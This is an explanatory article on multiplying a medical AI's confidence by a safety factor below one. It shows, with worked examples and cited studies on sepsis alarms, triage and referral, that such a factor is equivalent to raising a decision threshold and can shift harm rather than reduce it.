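# Multiplying a medical AI's confidence by a safety factor below one

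## The rule and the reasons given for it

Confidence discounting is a proposed safety rule for AI systems that make life-critical medical decisions. The system multiplies its confidence in an answer by a fixed number below one, and acts on the answer only if the product still meets a set threshold. Suppose the multiplier is 0.8 and the system may start treatment by itself only at 0.75 or above. If it concludes from a chest scan, with a confidence of 0.90, that the patient has a blood clot in the lung, the product is 0.72 and the patient goes to a clinician. At a confidence of 0.95, the product would be 0.76 and the system would start treatment.

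The system acts if γ × c ≥ t, where c is the *confidence*, a number between 0 and 1 that the model attaches to its own answer, read as the chance that the answer is right. In the example, the *discount factor* γ (gamma) is 0.8 and the *gate* t is 0.75. If the product is below the gate, the system follows the *default action*, which is referral to a clinician in the example and no treatment or no alarm in other systems. Whether a discount makes a system safer depends a good deal on the default action.

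Confidence is easy to confuse with *disease probability* (p), the model's estimated chance that the patient has the condition. If a model puts the chance of a clot at 0.10, its answer is "no clot" and its confidence in that answer is 0.90. Multiplying the confidence by a safety factor of 0.8 gives 0.72 and sends the patient to a clinician, but multiplying the disease probability by 0.8 gives 0.08, which makes "no clot" look even more certain. The rule as stated applies to confidence, and anyone implementing it in software has to be clear about that.

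Designers of medical AI already use gates without any discount. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025), a design for an uncertainty layer in medical decision support, accepts a prediction if its confidence score reaches a constant the user picks, and otherwise flags it for human review. The score is 1 − H/log K, where K is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over them. A model that gives its leading answer a probability of 0.90 and the only other answer 0.10 therefore scores only 0.53. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), on models that answer questions about medical images, uses confidence ratings from 1 to 10 and gives a gate at 6 as an example. Figures like 0.8 and 0.75 therefore mean little unless the designers say what scale the confidence is on.

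When the gate stops an answer and leaves the case to a person, the system *abstains*. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers, so a system that answers 150 of 200 scans has a coverage of 75%.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A model's *calibration*, the agreement between its stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers, determines whether a discount corrects its confidence or distorts it. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) defines calibration over groups of cases, so answers given at roughly 80% confidence should be right roughly 80% of the time. A single answer is either right or wrong, so one case can't show whether a model is calibrated. A model shows *overconfidence* when it states more certainty than its accuracy supports, and errors then get through with too little scrutiny. If it states less certainty than its accuracy supports, which is *underconfidence*,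 people receive cases that the model could have handled.

The usual summary number is the *expected calibration error*. The analyst sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group (ignoring its sign), and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Take 100 answers:

- 50 answers at 0.95, of which 40 are right (0.80): gap 0.15, times 50/100, gives 0.075
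- 30 answers at 0.80, of which 21 are right (0.70): gap 0.10, times 30/100, gives 0.030
- 20 answers at 0.60, of which 12 are right (0.60): gap 0, gives 0

The total is 0.105. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) proposes that vendors report this figure and hospitals verify it, and notes that the acceptable level depends on the context.

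Expected calibration error uses the absolute size of each gap, so it can fall even when overconfidence turns into underconfidence. Multiplying every confidence in the list by 0.8 lowers the error from 0.105 to 0.062 but leaves all three groups underconfident, including the one that was exactly right before.

The *Brier score* works case by case. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability of an event and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For three patients and one disease:

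- p = 0.9, disease present: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- p = 0.7, disease absent: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49
- p = 0.2, disease absent: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The mean is 0.18, and lower is better. Nearly all of it comes from the second patient, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The Brier score also reflects how well a model tells patients apart, which expected calibration error does not. If one patient in ten has the disease, a model that gives everybody a probability of 0.10 has a calibration error of 0 but cannot tell patients apart. Its Brier score is 0.09, and a model that can find the sick patients will score lower.

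### The case for a discount

Supporters assume that models tend to be overconfident. Tang and Chen's review of recent measurements found that the confidence medical models report does tend to exceed their accuracy. Tang and Chen attribute this to instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) and preference optimization (training it towards answers that people prefer), which raise accuracy but also inflate confidence. If reported confidence is usually too high, reducing it at least moves it in the right direction.

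Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, described a more worrying version of the problem in *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Lange and colleagues had seen models make fluent recommendations about patients from contexts they had never been trained on, with the same numeric confidence as for textbook cases. The article also reports that Marc Succi and colleagues tested 21 language models on 29 clinical vignettes. The models generally reached the right final diagnosis but were much weaker at keeping a broad list of possible diagnoses open along the way.

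The next reason is that a confident error in this setting can cause a death. In *Beyond overconfidence*, Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues (2026) argue that clinicians can't be counted on to catch such errors, citing studies in which radiologists and intensive-care staff followed confident but wrong suggestions. Lange attributes this to the mental effort of disagreeing with an articulate system, especially on a busy shift. When the system acts alone, there is no clinician to catch the error.

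A needless referral usually just takes some of a clinician's time, whereas a clot-dissolving drug given in error can cause a fatal bleed. If no clinician is free, though, referral delays care. *Just how sure are you?* adds that clinicians have to verify every suggestion from a system that only advises, so a system that suppresses its doubtful suggestions can reduce their work as well as errors.

The last argument is that a constant is easy to audit. A hospital can write 0.8 into a policy, and an inspector can check that the system applied it. Safety factors in engineering and drug dosing have the same appeal. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) make this argument for a related rule in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5, diagnose 6,689 cardiovascular cases from a hospital database. A formula scored each diagnosis as a weighted sum of the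 model's stated confidence, the similarity of its diagnosis to the one on record, and a score for suitable length. The formula overrode any diagnosis that scored below a fixed threshold, which was 0.55, 0.65 or 0.70 depending on how clear the model rated its own reasoning.

Yu and colleagues correctly call this an "explicit, auditable rule", but auditing the rule wouldn't show whether it protects anyone. Its weights add up to one, so it doesn't discount the total. The evidence that it improves safety is also weak. Overrides fell from 87.64% to 33.29% as the researchers tuned the settings, but the formula did the overriding, so the drop doesn't show that clinicians trusted the system more. The formula also uses the recorded diagnosis, which no hospital has for a new patient.

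### "Fear" modules and "humble" AI

Two recent proposals build caution into medical AI more elaborately. *Embedding Fear in Medical AI* (Thurzo and Thurzo, 2025) proposes a "fear module", a safety layer that runs continuously alongside the main system. "Fear" here is a metaphor for risk aversion. The module estimates the probability of harm and the uncertainty of that estimate, and applies penalties learned from near misses and past mistakes. When risk or uncertainty passes a preset limit, it hands the decision to a person.

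In Thurzo and Thurzo's worked example, an AI assistant is considering whether to recommend clipping an aneurysm, a bulging artery in the brain. It estimates a 7% risk of catastrophic bleeding, which is above the limit, and the patient's unusual anatomy makes the estimate uncertain. The module flags the case for the surgeon rather than vetoing the operation, because Thurzo and Thurzo want to avoid a system that blocks necessary treatment.

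The formula behind the flag is U = w₁R − w₂B − w₃UQ, where R is the risk, B the expected benefit, UQ the uncertainty, and the w's are adjustable weights. The system escalates when U falls below a threshold. The printed formula can't be what was intended, because a higher risk raises U and so makes escalation less likely. With all weights at 1, a benefit of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.20, a 7% risk gives U = −0.23 and a 50% risk gives U = +0.20, so the more dangerous operation is more likely to go ahead without review. Swapping the signs on risk and benefit would fix this.

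Thurzo and Thurzo also offer a simpler version, in which the module intervenes if the estimated risk of serious harm exceeds X% while confidence is below Y%. Designers would choose X and Y by replaying historical cases, much as one picks the cut-off for a diagnostic test. X would be higher in emergencies, so that the module interrupts less, and lower where there is time to spare. The amount of caution therefore changes with the setting, which is close to the opposite of a constant. They vary it because they fear overcaution, and they give the example of a triage system that requires a doctor's confirmation before a life-saving step when no doctor is available. They propose that the system carry on with low-risk support, such as monitoring, while it calls for help.

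Nobody has tested the module. Thurzo and Thurzo describe the approach as "purely theoretical at this stage" and acknowledge that no direct evidence shows that an AI with built-in "fear" does better than one without it.

The other proposal, BODHI, comes from MIT Critical Data, a research consortium led from MIT. *Beyond overconfidence* introduces it with a mostly fictional system called HECTOR, which gives a junior doctor a 72% probability, give or take 11, that a 78-year-old has fluid in the lungs, and then discloses that its training data came mostly from younger patients. The framework sorts cases by clinical complexity and by stakes. Routine cases need few prompts. The system asks questions when a case is complex and defers to a person when the stakes are high, even if the case looks simple. It does both when a case is complex and high-stakes. The high-stakes rule is the part of BODHI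 closest to the reasoning behind a discount, because it calls for caution based on the harm an error would do, whether or not the model is uncertain. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also warn against hesitation that makes a system useless in the clinic. Their paper is a conceptual synthesis and contains no experiment.

A companion paper, *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan, Benke and colleagues, 2026), reports a test of the BODHI framework. According to MIT News, in *How to create “humble” AI* (2026), this version of the framework includes an "Epistemic Virtue Score", a check meant to temper the model's confidence according to the uncertainty and complexity of each case. The researchers ran two small models from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, five times each on 200 vignettes from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult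 health conversations. With BODHI, the share of responses that included appropriate clarifying questions rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from zero to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

BODHI produced these huge changes by prompting the model twice, according to The Brighter Side of News article *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI*. The first prompt has the model estimate its uncertainty, list missing information and write one or two clarifying questions. The second has it use that analysis to write the reply. The rise in questions therefore largely shows that the models followed instructions. *BODHI Framework*, the project page of the MIT Critical Data consortium, says models should nearly always ask questions. By that standard, 97.3% is about right, but a rate that high can't show whether a model can identify when a question is needed.

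The overall quality scores are more informative. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 2.5% to 19.1%, a real gain from a very low base, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from 0.0% to 2.2%. Communication scores fell by about 12 points for both models. These figures don't measure whether the models' confidence came to match their accuracy, or whether a patient would have fared better. Lange, a co-author, told Managed Healthcare Executive in July 2026 that BODHI was still a research framework, that it had been tested only on vignettes, and that trials with working clinicians were to come.

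Both proposals vary the amount of caution from case to case, and neither group proposed or tested a constant multiplier. The main objection to a constant is that it contains no information about the individual case. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.90 both to a textbook case and to a patient unlike any in its training data, a factor of 0.8 lowers both to 0.72, and the system is no better at identifying which of the two needs a doctor.

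## What the multiplication does to a decision

When a system acts only if its confidence reaches a gate, multiplying the confidence by a constant has the same effect as raising the gate. The rule is to act if γ × c ≥ t. Dividing both sides by γ, which is positive, leaves the inequality pointing the same way, so the rule becomes:

c ≥ t/γ

With the factor of 0.8 and the gate of 0.75 from the opening example, t/γ is 0.9375, so the clot at 0.90 went to a clinician and the clot at 0.95 did not. If a programmer deleted the multiplication and raised the gate from 0.75 to 0.9375, the system would handle every patient the same way.

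Here are five cases with γ = 0.8 and a gate of 0.7, which the factor raises to 0.875:

| Confidence | After multiplying by 0.8 | Without the discount | With the discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.792 | acts | acts |
| 0.90 | 0.720 | acts | acts |
| 0.75 | 0.600 | acts | default action |
| 0.60 | 0.480 | default action | default action |
| 0.30 | 0.240 | default action | default action |

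(A confidence as low as 0.30 can only occur with four or more possible answers, because the leading answer out of three always has at least a third.)

The discount changes the decision only for cases with confidence from 0.70 up to 0.875, such as the case at 0.75. If the model is well calibrated, answers in that range are right between 70% and 87.5% of the time. Of 100 answers at 0.75, the discount therefore holds back 25 wrong ones and 75 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to those 100 patients next.

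A factor of 0.8 still lets through a wrong answer about an unfamiliar patient if the model's confidence is 0.99, which was Lange's worry. Stopping that answer at this gate would require γ to be below about 0.707, which would also stop every other answer with a confidence of 0.99 or less.

### What stays the same, and where the system shuts down

Multiplying every confidence score by the same positive constant preserves their order, so a case that scored higher than another still does. The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Because the order stays the same, multiplying every score by 0.8 does not change the AUROC.

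Multiplying every probability by the same factor also leaves the top answer unchanged. Suppose a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, so the first diagnosis still ranks highest. The new numbers add up to 0.8 instead of 1. If later software rescales them to add up to 1, it restores the original probabilities.

Confidence can't exceed 1, so the product can't exceed γ. If the gate is higher than γ, no case passes, however high the model's confidence. With a factor of 0.8 and a gate of 0.85, for example, the system never acts. A hospital that applies one factor to several systems could easily run into this, because the factor effectively raises high gates more than low ones. A factor of 0.8 raises a gate of 0.10 to 0.125, but a gate of 0.50 to 0.625.

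All this applies when the confidence is compared with a threshold. If the confidence sets a drug dose instead, multiplying it changes the dose, and a clinician who sees 0.72 on a screen may react differently from one who sees 0.90.

### Where the gate comes from

A gate of 0.7 isn't cautious or reckless in itself. It depends on how bad each kind of error is, and decision theory turns that into a formula. Take a patient who has a clot with probability p, and a system that can either treat or not treat. (When the system's answer is "clot", p is also its confidence.)

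- Treating is an error if there is no clot, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive.
- Not treating is an error if there is a clot, so its expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative.
- At the gate the two costs are equal, so (1 − t) × C_FP = t × C_FN.
- Solving for t gives t = C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed clot is nine times as bad as an unneeded treatment, the gate should be 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If the two are equally bad, it should be 0.50. A gate of 0.70 is right only if an unneeded treatment is about 2.3 times as bad as a missed clot.

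Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease and H is how much it harms a patient who doesn't. Substituting C_FN for B and C_FP for H gives the formula above.

The harm from a missed diagnosis is the difference treatment would have made, which is usually smaller than the whole harm of the disease. If 30 of every 100 untreated patients die and 10 of every 100 treated patients die, missing 100 patients leads to 20 extra deaths. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that people often measure different errors against different baselines, and finds this mistake in the cost table of a published credit-scoring dataset.

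Elkan also shows that a two-way decision depends on only one number, the gate. Multiplying both costs by ten doesn't change it. It can also be right to act on the less likely possibility. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud of that size would cost so much. A doctor who treats at a 10% chance of disease does the same.

### How the factor changes the costs

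Since every gate corresponds to a ratio of costs, raising the gate changes the ratio. The designer's gate t corresponds to C_FP/C_FN = t/(1 − t). The raised gate t/γ corresponds to t/(γ − t). Dividing the new ratio by the old one gives the amount by which the discount multiplies the relative cost of a false positive:

(1 − t)/(γ − t)

For γ = 0.8:

| Designer's gate | Raised gate | Designer's ratio of C_FP to C_FN | Ratio the system acts on | Multiplier |
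| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 7 | 1.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.625 | 1 to 1 | 1.67 to 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.875 | 2.33 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 3.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.9375 | 3 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 5.00 |

At a gate of 0.79 the multiplier is 21, and it grows without limit as the gate approaches 0.8. The effect of the same factor therefore ranges from mild to enormous, depending on the system's gate. An inspector who reads "factor 0.8, gate 0.7" in a hospital's policy can confirm that the software uses both numbers, but won't find it written there that the system now treats a false positive as seven times as bad as a miss.

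Djulbegovic and colleagues also write the gate in a form that makes the discount easier to interpret:

t = RV × H_rx/(RRR × M)

M is the risk of the bad outcome in a patient who has the disease and gets no treatment. RRR is the share of that risk that treatment removes, H_rx is the risk of harm from the treatment, and RV is the weight the patient puts on that harm relative to the outcome of the disease. Suppose M is 0.20, RRR is 0.75, H_rx is 0.03 and RV is 1, meaning the patient weighs the two equally. The gate is then 0.03/(0.20 × 0.75), or 0.20. A safety factor of 0.8 raises the gate to 0.25, as would setting RV to 1.25.

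In general, multiplying the probability by γ is the same as counting the treatment's harm 1/γ times. (In this version, patients with the disease also risk harm, so the extra weight reduces the net benefit of treating them too, which is why the multipliers in the table are all above 1.25.) A designer who wants to give harm from treatment more weight can therefore set RV to 1.25 and explain why. A doctor or patient can argue with that much more easily than with an unexplained 0.8.

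### Counting the same harm twice

The usual reason for a discount is that a wrong treatment can kill. But if the designers set the gate from the costs of errors, they have already counted those deaths. Suppose a hospital rates an unneeded clot-dissolving treatment at 7 units of harm, mostly because of fatal bleeds, and a missed clot at 3 units. Its gate is 7/(7 + 3), or 0.70. Now take 100 patients, each with a well-calibrated 0.75 probability of a clot:

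- Treating all of them harms the 25 without a clot, at a cost of 25 × 7 = 175 units.
- Treating none of them harms the 75 with a clot, at a cost of 75 × 3 = 225 units.

Treatment is better, and the gate of 0.70 allows it. With a factor of 0.8, the system withholds treatment, which adds 50 units of harm per 100 patients. At a probability of 0.85, withholding adds 150 units (255, against 105 with treatment). The discount prevents bleeds, but by the hospital's own figures the missed clots do more harm than those bleeds would have.

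(Djulbegovic and colleagues use "double counting" for a different problem, in which the event that treatment should prevent also defines the disease, as with a second clot in a patient who has already had one. The same event then enters both the probability and the costs.)

A discount that corrects overconfidence doesn't double count. Suppose answers at a stated confidence of 0.875 are right only 70% of the time. A hospital that requires a true probability of 0.70, given the consequences of errors, should then set the gate on stated confidence at 0.875. Multiplying stated confidence by 0.8 and keeping the gate at 0.70 has the same effect. Elkan recommends much the same for naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The user should use data to find the score that corresponds to the required probability, and put the gate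 there.

That is a good reason for a higher gate, but the size of the correction has to come from data, and a factor that is right at one gate can be wrong at another. Multiplying can also make low estimates less accurate. If a model assigns a disease probability of 0.02 to patients whose true risk is 0.10, multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.016, which is further from the truth. Shrinking every estimate toward the average risk would at least move both high and low estimates in the right direction.

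### Which way is cautious?

Unlike discounting confidence, discounting a disease probability makes the system more confident that the patient is well. Multiplying a disease probability of 0.30 by 0.8 lowers it to 0.24 and raises the probability of no disease from 0.70 to 0.76. An alarm with a threshold of 0.25 would fire for this patient before the discount but not after it.

The effect depends on which number the system multiplies and what happens when that number falls short of the gate:

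| Decision | Number multiplied | Default action | Errors that become rarer | Errors that become more common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound a sepsis alarm | Probability of sepsis | No alarm | False alarms | Missed sepsis |
| Operate | Probability that the patient needs surgery | No operation | Unneeded operations | Missed or late operations |
| Send a patient home | Confidence in "no serious disease" | The patient stays | Unsafe discharges | Needless stays |
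| Send a patient home | Probability of serious disease | The patient goes home | Needless stays | Unsafe discharges |

The two discharge systems in the table make the same decision, but the same safety factor shifts their results in opposite directions. Suppose a hospital lets the system discharge anyone whose probability of serious disease is below 2%. A patient at 2.4% should stay. Multiplying the disease probability by 0.8 gives 1.92%, so the system sends the patient home. If the software instead multiplies its confidence in "no serious disease", 0.976 becomes 0.78, below the 0.98 required for discharge. The result can never exceed 0.8, so the system sends nobody home. That is safe for the individual patient, but the hospital can't use the system to decide whom to discharge.

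The intuition behind a discount fits surgery best, because an operation is hard to undo and waiting is often possible. Even there, patients disagree about which error is worse. In Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), the ethicist Kathleen Creel argues that the patient's values should set the threshold for following up a suspicious scan, perhaps 90% for somebody who badly wants to avoid treatment and lower for somebody whose greatest fear is a missed cancer. The article says that the AI usually recommends follow-up automatically above a threshold of, say, 80%, which programmers often set, and that the doctor sees neither the threshold nor the probability. Multiplying the AI's confidence by a hidden factor of 0.8 would raise that threshold to 100%.

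### Alarms for sepsis and deterioration

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the clearest case where discounting the AI's confidence is likely to backfire, because early treatment saves lives and the default is to do nothing. None of the following studies multiplied confidence by a constant factor, but doing so is equivalent to raising the threshold for action, so their findings about thresholds apply directly.

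Three of the studies use version 2 of a sepsis predictor from Epic, the health-records company, which gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it silently on 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. As the gate rose, a larger share of alarms were correct, but more sepsis cases were missed. A gate of 9 gave the best balance between false alarms and missed cases. It caught 82.4% of sepsis cases and flagged 21.2% of all encounters, and 11.4% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. This means roughly 37,000 false alarms and 1,000 missed cases.

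A factor of 0.8 would raise that threshold from 9 to 11.25. Nurses would respond to fewer false alarms, but the system would miss some patients it now catches, in addition to the 1,000 it already misses. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm false alarms and missed patients cause, and a hospital might reasonably choose either. But it would be odd to describe the change simply as making the system safer.

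Very high gates don't make alarms reliable either. Dutta and colleagues found that alarms were right at most half the time, even at scores few patients reached. They also stress that the score isn't a probability. A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis, so a cost-based gate of 0.50 or 0.70 can't simply be set at 50 or 70 on this scale.

The same threshold can catch different shares of sepsis cases in different hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. Multiplying the model's scores by 0.8 would in effect raise the threshold by 3.5 points at Michigan and by more than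 9 at Emory, and nobody could tell from the factor how many cases either hospital would then miss.

The same studies show why hospitals want fewer alarms. Wong and colleagues calculate that, even with thresholds that missed 40% of cases, staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis occurring within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Tufts Medicine with a threshold of 25, Epic's suggested starting point. That threshold caught 62% of cases, with 6 false alerts for every true one when counting each hospital stay once, and about 24 when counting each prediction separately.

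Tuttle and colleagues also simulated reducing alerts by muting the system for eight hours after each one. The AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms were silencing later alerts that mattered. Multiplying every confidence score by the same safety factor wouldn't lower the AUROC, because it doesn't change how the predictions rank.

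When an event is rare, a threshold that sounds sensible can suppress nearly all alarms. Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, built a very well-calibrated score for deterioration in cardiac intensive care (expected calibration error 0.001). At a threshold of 0.72, only 621 of 160,748 windows of monitoring data passed, and the system caught 12.9% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated. Deterioration followed only 4.4% of windows, so a well-calibrated score seldom comes close to 0.72. Multiplying the score by 0.8 would have had the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.90.

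### Errors in both directions

Triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, is harder still, because the same system can underestimate the urgency of some cases and overestimate that of others. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, soon after its launch in January 2026, in what Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. The researchers wrote 60 vignettes and varied the circumstances of each to get 960 responses, according to the abstract on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's page *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

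The tool rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure to see someone within 24 to 48 hours, when they needed to go to an emergency department immediately. It also correctly identified only 35% of the non-urgent cases, according to Pulse Today, a news site for British doctors. OpenAI told Pulse Today that the test didn't reflect how people typically use the tool and that it keeps updating the model, so the figures may not describe the current version.

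A single factor would do little for a system like this. Discounting its estimate of the probability of an emergency would make it miss more emergencies. Discounting its confidence in "this can wait" would catch some of the emergencies it misses, but would also send more people to hospital needlessly, which the tool was already doing too often. The tool needs to be better at ranking patients with ketoacidosis above patients with colds, and multiplication can't improve its ranking.

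Other triage tools have done better, though they also under-triage some patients and over-triage others. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The same study had the highest rate of each. The study with the lowest under-triage rate may have defined under-triage more strictly, and its tool over-triaged 27% of the emergency-department patients to hospital. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage.

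### When the default action is a referral

Supporters usually state the rule so that a case that falls short goes to a clinician. Referral carries its own loss, even though it looks like the safest default. In the earlier example of 100 patients with a 0.75 probability of a clot, treating all of them gives a loss of 175 units and treating none gives 225. If a doctor can review each case promptly and reliably for a loss of 1 unit per patient, referring all of them gives a loss of 100 units. The discount then reduces the total loss, whereas it increased it when the default was no treatment. If the only doctor on duty is busy and the delay raises the loss to 2 units per patient, referral gives a loss of 200 units, and the system should treat the patients without referring them.

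The same reasoning gives the confidence threshold for acting without a referral. Acting on an answer with confidence c has an expected loss of (1 − c) × E, where E is the loss from acting wrongly, and a referral has a loss of R. Acting is at least as good as referring when c is at least 1 − R/E. In the clot example with prompt review, this threshold is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.857.

The discounted gate of 0.875 from earlier is very close to this, but only by luck. The designers had set their gate at 0.70 as if there were no doctor to ask, and the discount roughly made up for that. If they had allowed for the doctor and set the gate at 0.857, a factor of 0.8 would have stopped the system from ever treating anyone.

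Leaving a patient untreated has an expected loss of p × 3, so a referral, with a loss of 1, is better than no treatment whenever p is above one third. The hospital therefore needs two thresholds: leave the patient untreated below 0.33, refer between 0.33 and 0.857, and treat above that. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) has the same structure, with a diagnostic test in place of the doctor. Multiplying the disease probability by 0.8 effectively raises both thresholds. A patient with a probability of 0.38 drops to 0.304, so the system leaves that patient untreated without a doctor's review. Multiplying the confidence in each answer instead effectively lowers the lower threshold, so the system refers more patients to the doctor.

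If the discount sends 40 of a hospital's 200 daily cases to a clinician, and each takes five minutes, the hospital needs more than three extra hours of clinician time every day. The review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends choosing alert thresholds together with the supply of beds and staff, and recalculating the best threshold as that supply changes. A constant safety factor doesn't adjust to such changes, for example when a night shift has only one doctor.

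Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, National Health Service guidance that draws on interviews, gives a similar warning. It says that an "over-conservatively calibrated" algorithm produces too many false alarms and staff begin to ignore them. The extra work can overwhelm staff and make other patients less safe, which makes staff more likely to ignore the next alarm. The guidance describes this mechanism but does not measure it. In this guidance, a cautious alarm is one that goes off too often. Discounting the probability of disease would make it go off less often, whereas discounting confidence, with referral as the default, would add to the cases waiting for staff.

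### Separate gates for "yes" and "no"

If one error is worse than the other, an alternative is to be cautious about only one of the two answers. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, simulated this for AI that reads scans for cancer. They compared the results with those of a clinician working alone, whose score they set at zero, and for illustration counted a missed cancer as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

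When the AI made every decision, it scored about 0.041 for patients. Lehner and Yeo then let it decide only when it was confident, using symmetric gates for "cancer" and "no cancer". The AI settled about 65% of cases, and the clinician read the rest without its help. In the most favourable setting, where the AI and the clinician tended to disagree about different patients, the score rose to 0.078. When they set the "no cancer" gate so high that the AI could never clear a patient by itself, the score fell to 0.066, which was still 61% above the AI alone.

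So patients did slightly worse with the extra caution, because the default action for a patient the AI would have cleared was a reading by a clinician, and clinicians make mistakes too. The hospital gained. Lehner and Yeo assumed an 80% chance that a review would expose a cancer missed because of the AI, with a heavy penalty for the hospital, and only a 1% chance that anyone would notice a cancer found because of it. Under those assumptions, symmetric gates were best for patients in the setting where they were worst for the hospital. The stricter gate for "no cancer" removed nearly all of the hospital's exposure and left both patients and the hospital better off than with no AI.

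A discount could reproduce Lehner and Yeo's stricter gate, though they didn't test one. If the software multiplied its confidence by a factor below the gate only when its answer was "no cancer", no such answer could pass, and a clinician would read every one of those scans. Applying the same factor to both answers would also hold back the confident findings of cancer, which in the simulation were the ones worth letting the AI act on.

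## Other ways to lower confidence

Multiplying by a constant is only one of several ways to make a model's output less confident. The methods differ in what they do to high and low numbers, and in whether they can change which cases look safest to act on. The table applies them to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a clot, when the model's probability of "yes" is 0.99 or 0.60. (At those values the probability is also the model's confidence in its answer.)

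| Method | Formula | 0.99 becomes | 0.60 becomes | Can it reorder cases? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant factor, γ = 0.9 | γ × p | 0.891 | 0.540 | No |
| Temperature scaling, T = 1.5 | log-odds ÷ T | 0.955 | 0.567 | Not with two possible answers |
| Shrinkage toward a base rate, γ = 0.9, π = 0.10 | γp + (1 − γ)π | 0.901 | 0.550 | Not with one base rate for everybody |
| Shafer's discounting, β = 0.9 | β × belief, the rest to "unknown" | 0.891, with 0.100 unknown | 0.540, with 0.100 unknown | Not with one source and one β |
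| Case-dependent factor, m from 0.7 to 1.7 | m × c | 0.693 to 1.683 | 0.420 to 1.020 | Yes |

The last column matters most because a method must change the order of cases to get better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Any method that keeps the order, as a constant factor does, has the same effect as moving the confidence threshold.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a number T. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, and the logarithm of 99 is 4.595. Dividing that by 1.5 gives 3.063, which means odds of about 21 to 1, or a probability of 0.955. A T above 1 pulls probabilities toward 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them toward 0 or 1. With more than two possible answers, the software divides the model's raw score for each answer by T before turning the scores into probabilities.

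*MedBayes-Lite* describes how people use the method: they fit the single number T on cases held out from training, and the model's top answer never changes. The data can therefore show that a model needs no correction, or that it is underconfident and needs a T below 1. A safety factor below one can only lower the number. (A T fitted on one group of patients may still be wrong for another.)

Temperature scaling treats both answers alike. A clot probability of 0.01 becomes 0.045, so confidence in "no clot" falls from 0.99 to 0.955, the same drop as for "clot" at 0.99. Applying temperature scaling to the disease probability therefore gives the same result as applying it to the confidence, which isn't true of multiplying by a constant factor.

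Temperature scaling also can't block every case, as a constant factor γ does when the gate is above γ. With T = 1.5 and a gate of 0.95, a case passes if its original confidence was at least 0.988. But very confident errors get through more easily. At an original confidence of 0.99, the implied chance of error is 1%. Temperature scaling with T = 1.5 raises that to 4.5%, while a constant factor of 0.9 raises it to 10.9%. If the main worry is a fluent, confident mistake about an unfamiliar patient, T = 1.5 offers less protection than γ = 0.9.

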